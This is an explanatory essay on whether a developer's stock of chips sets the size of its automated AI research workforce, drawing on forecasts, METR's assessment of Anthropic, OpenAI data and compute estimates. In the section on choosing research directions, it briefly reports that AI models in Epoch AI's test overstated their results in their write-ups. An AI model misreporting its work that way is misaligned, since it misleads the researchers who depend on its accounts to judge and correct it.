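# Computing power as the size of an automated AI research workforce

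## Why would chips become the research workforce?

In automated AI research, AI systems do all the work that human researchers and engineers did before. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report on an expert workshop that this Georgetown University institute hosted, defines that work broadly, as the science and engineering "that improves the capabilities of AI systems". AI models run on chips, so a developer with a model good enough to do this work could enlarge its research staff by running more copies, up to the limit of its hardware. On this argument, the developer with the most chips would have the largest research workforce and would therefore progress faster than its rivals.

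### People, chips and ideas

According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a developer can make better models by using more computing power or by improving its software. Software here means everything except the hardware, including the model's architecture, the training method, the data and the tools around the finished system. Better software comes from research, in which people think of changes and write the code to try them, and chips run the trials. People and chips each limit how useful the other can be, as Tadepalli points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), so researchers with no chips cannot learn which of their ideas work.

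The supply of experienced researchers grows slowly, even though developers compete for them with high salaries. Tom Davidson wrote in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) that new researchers may need years before they can contribute at the cutting edge. Even suddenly doubling the number of researchers would less than double the pace of research, because people duplicate one another's work and some tasks cannot be divided. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, doubts that hiring any number of people could have given Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as much help as it now gets from its own AI.

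Spending can increase the supply of chips much faster. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At an annual rate, that is about ninety times the 2023 figure, though part of the money pays for serving customers. The company has committed to spending roughly $800 billion more, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of its stock-market prospectus.

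If a model can do a researcher's job, a developer can buy research labour by buying chips. Once it has one excellent AI researcher, it can also run a thousand copies without training each one, which no employer of humans can do. This kind of buying has begun on a small scale. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

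### Training, running and effective compute

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, chips adjust the weights step by step until the model performs well. This happens once per model, and *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that it takes about three months for a new leading system. Inference is running the model with its finished weights to do work. The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token takes some computation. A copy is one running instance of a model working as a researcher. Thousands of copies can share the same weights, but each needs its own chip time to produce its tokens.

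A developer's compute stock is all the chips it can use at a given time, owned or rented. Analysts usually count it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the arithmetic performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Some of the stock serves customers. The rest, called research compute, is used to train new models, run the AI researchers, and test research ideas. The chips used for testing are called experiment compute, which matters because the AI researchers and their experiments compete for the same hardware.

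Chips alone do not fix what a developer can do, since better methods get more out of each one. Software efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. Davidson built it into a single measure in a longer report of 2023 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy:

effective compute = software efficiency × physical compute

In Davidson's example, one arithmetic operation spent on training with 2025 software may achieve as much as ten with 2020 software. Efficiency improves both in training a model of a given quality and in running it. Forethought estimates that both kinds of efficiency double about every six months, a compromise between estimates of eight months for training and about four months based on the falling cost of running models. The compromise is rough because the four-month figure also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins.

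Multiplying the two quantities is a simplification because it assumes that a good method works equally well at every size of training run. Many methods bring substantial gains only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: a design that is 1.1 times as efficient as its predecessor in a small run could be 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A developer with few chips would gain less from such a discovery than a developer with many, even if both understood it fully.

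### The feedback loop

Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI workers. In Davidson's model, the number of AI workers is proportional to the number of chips running them multiplied by software efficiency. If those workers are AI researchers, their discoveries enlarge or improve the workforce that makes the next discoveries. This process, called the software feedback loop, can continue without new chips.

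Progress could speed up or die down, depending on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose research effort doubles. If software efficiency then more than doubles, the next doubling arrives sooner than the last, and progress accelerates. If it less than doubles, the initial burst fades. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of software for each doubling of research labour, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 that includes both outcomes, and they give acceleration about even odds. The experts at CSET's workshop also disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off.

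Similar feedback loops exist for hardware, since AI could help design chips and robots could help build them, but these loops are slower. A new chip factory takes years to build, as Davidson and colleagues note, while a new model takes months. Early in automation, each developer would therefore mostly work with the chips it already had or had on order.

The loop does not by itself increase any developer's relative advantage. If two developers have the same model but one has three times as many chips, doubling software efficiency for both lets each run twice as many copies, and the ratio between them stays at three to one. The ratio of their effective compute grows only if the developer with more chips also finds improvements faster and keeps them to itself.

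### The argument step by step

The full case for the chip-rich developer has five premises, and each raises questions that evidence can at least partly answer.

1. *AI can do the research.* Anthropic, which calls the end point recursive self-improvement, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the trend leads there "given enough compute" but that "we are not there yet". So it matters how much AI research models already do.
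2. *The number of copies grows with the number of chips.* Here one has to ask how many AI researchers a stock of chips could run, and which chip specification limits the number.
3. *The number of experiments grows with the number of chips.* Because copies and experiments draw on one stock, the answer turns on how a developer would divide its chips between them.
4. *More copies and more experiments mean faster progress.* This is the premise with the most ways to go wrong. A few strong researchers may be better than many weak ones, extra copies may add little when they all work at the same time, and more researchers may not make up for too few experiments.
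5. *Rivals cannot quickly get as many chips or take the results.* The awkward fact for this premise is that developers with far fewer chips are only months behind.

Therefore the developer with the most research compute pulls ahead. To show how much slower developers with fewer chips would progress, published scenarios assign speeds to this leader and to its followers.

The word "all" in the definition of automated AI research matters because any tasks left to humans limit how much extra AI copies can add. Davidson's 2023 report models research as many different tasks. If AI takes over half of them, people can concentrate on the other half, and research output at least doubles. Adding more copies raises output further, but the human half becomes the bottleneck. On Davidson's best guess about the strength of this bottleneck, even an unlimited number of copies would raise output only about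 eightfold. If AI does three quarters of the tasks, the increase ranges from about 4 times to about 60 times, depending on the number of copies. Extra chips therefore help under partial automation, but they help far more as the last human tasks disappear. Even then, in the same model, a limited supply of compute for experiments can hold back software progress however many researchers there are.

The supply of chips is lopsided. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But newly added capacity doubles every nine months, so most chips in use are recent, and these shares could shift faster than in an industry whose equipment lasts for decades. National shares overstate the gap between individual developers, because several American companies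 split the American total.

A rival may find it easier to take the results of AI research than to get the chips. It can steal a model's weights, copy the methods behind it, or distil it by training a cheaper model on its answers. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can make up most of it overnight by such means, and adds that the leading laboratories are not on course to secure themselves against a state. But a rival that stole the leader's model would still have fewer chips, so it would run fewer copies and would have to steal again when the leader's copies produced something better.

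### Faster than before, and faster than rivals

Two claims are often made together in this debate. The first, about absolute speed, is that automation makes AI research faster than it was when humans did it. Forecasters express this as a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster research advances with AI researchers than with humans alone, though definitions vary. The second, about relative speed, is that automation makes developers with many chips faster relative to developers with few.

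Evidence for the absolute claim is not evidence for the relative one. For instance, Cotra reads METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as showing that the company's models have lately improved about twice as fast as in the year before, mostly because of AI. Its rivals may have doubled their pace too. If they did, the gap in capability would stay the same, but the lead in calendar time would shrink, because a follower that needed a year to reach the leader's present position would now need six months. A developer might also speed up because it automates research earlier than others. That advantage can vanish once the others have equally good models, whereas an advantage in chips would remain.

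A small calculation shows how automation could change relative speed. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If two developers have equally good human staff but one has three times the chips, only the second term differs, and the leader progresses 3^0.45, or about 1.6, times as fast as the follower. If AI did all the research, the leader would also have three times the copies. If those copies did three times the work, the inputs to both terms would triple, and the leader would progress 3 times as fast as the follower. Both developers could be much faster than before, but if automation made the follower five times as fast as it used to be, it would make the leader about nine times as fast as it used to be.

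The figure of 3 is generous because copies that work side by side get in each other's way, much as people do. Cotra notes that a team of ten people does not do ten times as much valuable work in an hour as one person. If extra copies added nothing, the ratio would fall to 1.6, the advantage that better-equipped laboratories already have in this formula. The relative claim therefore depends on where the true ratio lies between 1.6 and 3.

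### From a takeoff model to a claim about rivals

The idea began as an account of how fast AI would advance in absolute terms. Davidson's 2023 report, which credits Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas, estimated how long it would take AI to advance from easily automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating every one of them. Its median simulation gave about three years. The simulation tracked the largest training run, total spending and economic growth, but did not model competition between developers. It already contained several parts of the later argument: a workforce that grows with chip spending, chip quality and software, and experiments that need chips of their own.

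Two years later, Davidson and colleagues noted that more chips for running models would be like a larger pool of researchers, and that an explosion of progress through software alone would concentrate power among those who own the chips and the algorithms. Anthropic, itself an AI developer, has since made the relative claim. Its policy paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), argues that more chips allow more experiments, that more experiments yield better algorithms, and that the resulting lead will last, especially as models take over the research. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, since the paper calls for tighter limits on chips for its Chinese competitors. It also concedes that those competitors have stayed close through loopholes in the export rules and through distillation. The argument assumes that rivals cannot get the chips or take the results, which by Anthropic's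 own account is not yet true and would require government action.

Parrack's essay, which Forethought published in October 2026, makes this argument most explicitly. Parrack writes that as AI improves, a compute advantage "converts increasingly into a speed and manpower advantage". Manpower grows roughly in proportion to chips, so a country with nine times the compute, Parrack's estimate for the United States against China, could put about nine times as many AI workers into its economy and armed forces. Research speed grows less than proportionally. Parrack's figure for one leading American laboratory against a Chinese counterpart is about 1.9 times the speed from 3.5 times the chips.

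Parrack uses this to argue that the United States has room to run its research below full speed. Others use the same link between chips and research to propose slowing AI down everywhere. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers move chips from work on new capabilities to customers and safety research, with independent auditors checking the split. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

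## How much AI research do models already do?

AI models now write most of the code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they complete many research tasks that would take a person a few hours. People still choose most of what to investigate. Success at single tasks, faster overall progress, and the ability to run a research project alone each need separate evidence, because one does not establish the next.

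### Research labour bought with chips

OpenAI's researchers hand much of their work to coding agents, models that write and run code over many steps with little supervision. In October 2026, these agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models. Monitoring mostly requires spotting signs of trouble, while serving code has to be correct and fast on many chips at once.

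The 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so it does not mean that AI does 46% of the research. Researchers presumably hand over what they expect an agent to manage. In an earlier post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI sorted the agents' output by kind of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. Of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI had an AI system judge which tasks succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

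The median researcher's daily use of these agents rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 by the November post, at the prices outside customers pay. Some researchers used up to $23,000 a day, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, comparable to a well-paid engineer's annual salary. The real cost to OpenAI is probably lower, because list prices include a profit margin. But OpenAI also gives up the customer revenue or experiments that the same chips could have supported.

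In that sense a developer already buys research labour with chips. Before June 2026, agents across OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August the organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Agent time includes failed attempts, so an hour of it is not equal to an hour of skilled work. Spending and running time measure how much labour OpenAI buys, but not how much research it gets.

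The number of experiments per researcher is closer to a measure of output, and in August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI says its available compute also grew a lot over this period, so the agents may not explain the whole increase. It also expects compute to become a more important limit on progress as other limits disappear.

### Is progress faster?

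METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the effect on progress directly. Over eleven weeks ending in late October 2026, it had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time employees working inside Anthropic. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It did not test the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

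The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

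*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that internal models, which the public has not seen, rule out the possibility that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. With released models alone, one could argue that this is what happened. Mowshowitz notes that the newest of the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

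METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This attribution is the hardest part for outsiders to check, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details could help its competitors move faster.

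There are also reasons to suspect that 1.9 is too high. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's models also score close to the maximum on more and more of its benchmarks, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

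Anthropic's own estimate is not far from METR's. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, a private version of the report put the central estimate just below a doubling and called more than a doubling plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

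In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own work, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

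Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different account a month later, in an interview that The News International published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements could be true if the latest models owe more to AI than those in the October data, or if AI kept progress steady while good ideas became harder to find. But the October report deserves more weight than an executive's description of the same laboratory, because it is based on measurements.

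The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the pace of research. AI writes most of the code at both companies, but METR estimates that one has doubled its pace of research, while the other measured no speed-up.

### How much work does AI add?

A doubling of progress would imply a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, reasons that a model's capability grows through software efficiency and training compute, and that only software has sped up. If each used to supply half of the growth, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total while compute keeps its old pace. If software used to supply two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

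Cotra models software progress with the same kind of formula as Greenblatt, but gives research labour and experiment compute equal exponents of 0.5. If AI adds only labour, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough final guess is a tenfold uplift, close to the roughly twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff report informally.

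This result is sensitive to its starting point. METR's figure for all developers' models is lower, with progress only 1.4 times as fast. If that figure is right and software used to supply half of the growth, software has to improve 1.8 times as fast. That takes about three times the labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that this implies each researcher gets more than twice as much done. The argument depends on whether other work limits how much code researchers can produce. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of the other work, they could only double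 their code output even if coding took no time at all. An eightfold increase suggests either that coding can partly replace other work or that much of the new code is worth little.

Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. AI-written code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same thing, and some of it would never have been worth writing by hand. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion, and Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." Kwa also guesses that overall research would double in speed only when individual researchers produce about 3.5 times as much as before, far below Cotra's figure of ten.

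Researchers' own estimates don't settle how much AI helps them. In a May 2026 METR survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. When Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as making every employee four times as fast at everything. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report found that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions poorly.

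Controlled trials can underestimate how much AI helps. METR's trial in early 2025 found that developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, 30% to 50% of developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. This excluded the tasks on which AI helps most, so METR said in February 2026 that its newer estimate was probably a lower bound on the speedup.

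### Choosing what to try

In all of this evidence, people direct the work. Two tests instead gave models an open-ended research problem, and the models did badly on both.

For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could run experiments worth thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

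*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two research questions whose answers the original researchers had not yet published. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Together the two tests cover only three problems, and developers have released stronger models since. Still, the failures fit what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers there described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

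Models do far better when a computer can score each attempt, because they can try many changes and keep whatever works. For example, Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Choosing a research direction is harder because the researcher may not learn whether the idea was good until after a long and expensive experiment.

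Models are getting better at work that leaves more of the choices to them. On the coding tasks that Anthropic's staff specified least, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. These tasks require the model to decide how to build something, which is still easier than deciding what is worth building.

### What a copy is worth today

The better a copy is at bounded tasks, the more of a person's work it can take over, but it can work without that person only if it can also choose what to try. Without that ability it is an assistant, and a developer can use only as many assistants as its researchers can direct and check.

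This also reduces the advantage of having more chips. Suppose that only people can do a fraction *h* of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and that AI gets the rest done *s* times as fast. Research then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

If people must do a fifth of the work and AI does the rest ten times as fast, research goes about 3.6 times as fast as before. If a rival has twice as many chips and they double the speed of the AI part, its research goes about 4.2 times as fast as before, only 17% faster than the first developer's. If AI could do everything, the same extra chips would make the rival twice as fast as the first developer. The calculation overstates the benefit of extra chips, since it ignores both experiments and the losses when many copies work at once.

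The formula also implies that, however fast AI becomes, research can go ten times as fast only if the work left to people used to take less than a tenth of their time, or if AI speeds up that work too. Choosing ideas, interpreting results and meeting colleagues plausibly take more than a tenth. Cotra's estimate therefore requires AI to help researchers with thinking as well as coding.

A copy that picks bad ideas still uses experiment compute to test them, as the models in Epoch AI's test did. If it then exaggerates its results, a person has to spend time finding the mistake. A thousand such copies could slow a laboratory down, unless each attempt takes little compute and a computer can score it.

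The chip argument is already partly true. OpenAI turns chips into research labour on a large scale, and AI has probably made Anthropic's research considerably faster. But people still set the direction at these companies, so a developer cannot yet enlarge its research staff simply by adding chips. That would require models that can do the whole job. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but one could come sooner. In one extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, which Mowshowitz quotes, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027, and the research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

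## How many AI researchers could a stock of chips run?

Suppose a developer had a model that could do a researcher's whole job. To find how many such researchers it could run, one divides the computation its chips supply by the computation each researcher needs:

number of researchers = (chips given to running researchers × useful computation per chip × software efficiency) ÷ computation needed per researcher

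Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the same ratio in an economic model of AI research. They write it as *AK*/*c*, where *K* is the computation available for running models, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *c* is the computation that one AI researcher needs. *K* combines the first two terms of the formula above. If only a fifth of *K* goes to research, they multiply *c* by five, which cuts the number of AI researchers to a fifth.

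Software efficiency, *A*, is an index with no natural unit. If *c* describes a researcher running on today's software, *A* equals 1 today and matters only for projections.

"One researcher" here means as much research every 24 hours as a human does in one working day. A single AI copy might do more if it writes quickly and runs around the clock, or less if it is slow or wordy.

### How many chips developers have

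The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers five American developers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute stock, H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
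| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI compares chips by their peak number of 8-bit operations per second. By that measure, one Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The estimates include rented chips, which make up nearly all of what OpenAI and Anthropic use.

The OpenAI estimate is the best supported. The company disclosed that its chips drew about 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases matched the mix of chips Nvidia sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also describes a separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending, which gives 1.64 million. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three quarters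 of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips, or growth late in the year, could explain the difference. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the main unknown is how much of the parent company's hardware the AI laboratory gets.

These figures are already out of date. OpenAI's stock of chips grew about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025, and the company has committed to spending roughly three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. Anthropic's spending is growing faster, about fourfold a year, as You found. If each company's stock grows as fast as its spending, both will have around five million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. They can also expand by outbidding other users for compute. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the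 end of 2025, and the five developers together probably used less than half.

Only part of a stock of chips is used for research. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its chips to develop models and the rest to serve customers.

### What one researcher needs

An H100 can perform almost 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second on paper, but in practice it spends much of its time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes that chips running models achieve 5% to 30% of their peak. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a model of chip performance to 111 test runs and found that chips reached about 65% of peak when arithmetic was the limit. But when a model writes its answer, the limit is usually how fast the chip can read its memory.

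The computation each AI researcher needs per working day is the operations per token times the tokens per day. For each token, a model performs about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, per active parameter (a weight it uses for that token). Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token would take 100 to 600 billion operations. This rule leaves out the work of looking back over earlier text, which grows with the length of that text and which research agents would do a lot of. In the coding sessions that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses to test chips, the model's input averages 27,000 tokens per step.

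The number of tokens in a working day is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI tried two approaches. If people think at about 380 words per minute, eight hours of thought comes to 240,000 tokens. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million tokens per eight-hour day. The higher range deserves more weight because it comes from a model doing technical work, while the lower figure assumes that a model needs only as many tokens as a person to do the same work.

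Company spending gives a rough cross-check. Apple reportedly lets some engineers use $300 worth of AI a day, enough for about 5 million tokens of output from Claude Opus 4.7. Epoch AI estimates that Meta averages about 1 million per employee. But those tokens assist people who are still working, and replacing a person could take many more. In *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, the assumed figure dropped from about 140 million tokens per working day to about 10 million between one version and the next.

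The first models able to do all of an AI researcher's job could need an especially large amount of computing power to run. Today's models often do better when they think for longer, so a developer might reach full automation by letting models think for a very long time. Forethought considers a case in which a model needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

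### A laboratory with a million H100-equivalents

Suppose a laboratory with about as much computing power as Anthropic or Meta had at the end of 2025 uses 5% of its chips to run AI researchers.

1. Five percent of one million is 50,000 H100-equivalents.
2. At 10% utilization, each performs about 200 trillion operations per second.
3. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 200 billion operations per token, so each H100-equivalent produces 1,000 tokens per second. Together they produce about 4.3 trillion tokens a day.
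4. If a working day of research takes 4 million tokens, the laboratory can run about 1.1 million researchers.

By Epoch AI's rough count, the frontier laboratories together employ about 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. So even a small share of one laboratory's chips could in principle run a hundred times as many automated researchers as all the laboratories have staff. But a tenfold error in any input would change this result tenfold.

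| Assumption | Value used | Researchers at a tenth of that value | Researchers at ten times that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 11 million | 110,000 |
| Tokens per working day | 4 million | 11 million | 110,000 |
| Utilization | 10% | 110,000 | 11 million (a ceiling no real system reaches) |

If all three assumptions were too optimistic by a factor of ten, the laboratory could run only about 1,100 researchers. That is unlikely, partly because a larger model uses more computation per token but may need fewer tokens to finish a task, so the errors would tend to offset each other.

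Epoch AI's estimate from October 2025 has a similar spread. Epoch calculated that all the chips OpenAI was then using to run models, about 480,000 H100-equivalents, could match 7 million workers on tasks that AI can do, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is about 15 workers per H100-equivalent, compared with 22 in the example above. An older method, which divides the available computation by an estimate of what a human brain performs, gives only about 100,000 workers for the same chips. Token counts are the better guide, because the older method relies on a very uncertain figure for the brain and assumes that a model needs as much computation as a brain does.

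The number of agents a chip can serve at once can now be checked against real hardware. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays real coding sessions and measures how many agents a system can serve simultaneously at an acceptable speed. Wccftech reports 57.5 agents per chip for Nvidia's recent GB300 and 1.4 for the older H200. Epoch AI counts an H200 as one H100-equivalent and chips of the GB300's generation as about 2.5 each. So 50,000 H100-equivalents could serve about 1.15 million agents if they were GB300s, but only 70,000 if they were H200s.

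Some of that sixteenfold gap comes from tuning, since Nvidia optimised the GB300 setup itself, while Artificial Analysis put together the H200 setup. The rest suggests that H100-equivalents, which measure only arithmetic, are a poor measure of how many agents a chip can run. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds the same at a larger scale, with the capacity to run agents growing 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A better count would include memory, as the AI 2027 scenario attempted to do in 2025.

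### Reusing the training chips

A quicker estimate starts from the chips that trained the model, which can be used to run it once training ends. In their 2025 report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson estimated that enough chips to train a leading model of that time could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words per second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

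The number is so large because training involves an enormous amount of text. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running, since the model has to process the text and then work backwards to adjust its weights. Chips that trained a model on *D* tokens in *T* seconds could therefore produce about 3*D*/*T* tokens per second. If each copy writes *s* tokens per second,

number of copies = 3*D* ÷ (*T* × *s*)

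For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens in three months, with copies that each write 13 tokens (about ten words) per second, the formula gives roughly 440,000 copies. The model's size doesn't affect this number because a larger model needs proportionally more computing power both to train and to run. But larger models usually train on more text, which is why the number of copies has been rising.

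This method needs fewer guesses than the full count, but it probably overestimates, because chips tend to achieve less of their peak when they run a model than when they train one. It also assumes that the developer uses all its training chips to run copies, at least until the next training run, and uses any efficiency gains to run more copies rather than faster ones.

Each copy may also do less work than a full researcher. A copy writing 13 tokens per second around the clock produces about 1.1 million tokens a day. If a working day of research takes 4 million, as in the example above, the 440,000 copies do the work of about 125,000 people. Eth and Davidson's "millions of top-notch human researchers" holds only if each copy matches a top researcher, and they warn that early systems might not.

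### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

Full automation could mean replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI or with a million much better ones, and these would have very different effects on progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) defines it as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, and multiplies the two numbers to get 900 times as much research labour. This figure is a convention for Forethought's forecasts, not an estimate of what any stock of chips could run. The laboratory in the example has enough chips to replace about 1,200 human researchers in this way, if running one copy 30 times as fast takes no more computing power than running 30 copies at normal speed.

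The figure of 900 is a fair measure of labour only if making a copy 30 times as fast is worth as much as running 30 copies, but in Forethought's own model the extra speed is worth more. Software progress becomes 2.8 times as fast with 30 times as many researchers and 5.5 times as fast with researchers who work 30 times as fast. This is because a fast researcher can build each step on the last, while researchers working side by side duplicate effort. Together, the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast. If numbers counted as much as speed, progress would be 30 times as fast.

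Speed is also harder to increase than the number of copies. When a chip serves more agents at once, each runs more slowly, so a developer that wants very fast copies has to run fewer of them. If a day's work takes 4 million tokens, a copy would have to write about 1,400 tokens per second to do thirty days' work every 24 hours. The fastest target in Artificial Analysis's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, is 180 tokens per second. At that speed, a copy could do thirty days' work in a day only if a day's work took about half a million tokens. Thirty-fold speed therefore probably requires models that use fewer tokens for the same work or hardware built for speed, while running more copies requires only more of the same chips.

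### More copies from the same chips

If efficiency doubles every six months, as Forethought estimates, the laboratory's 50,000 H100-equivalents could run 4.3 million researchers after a year, up from 1.1 million. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. This suggests an even faster rate, although not all of the decline comes from better software.

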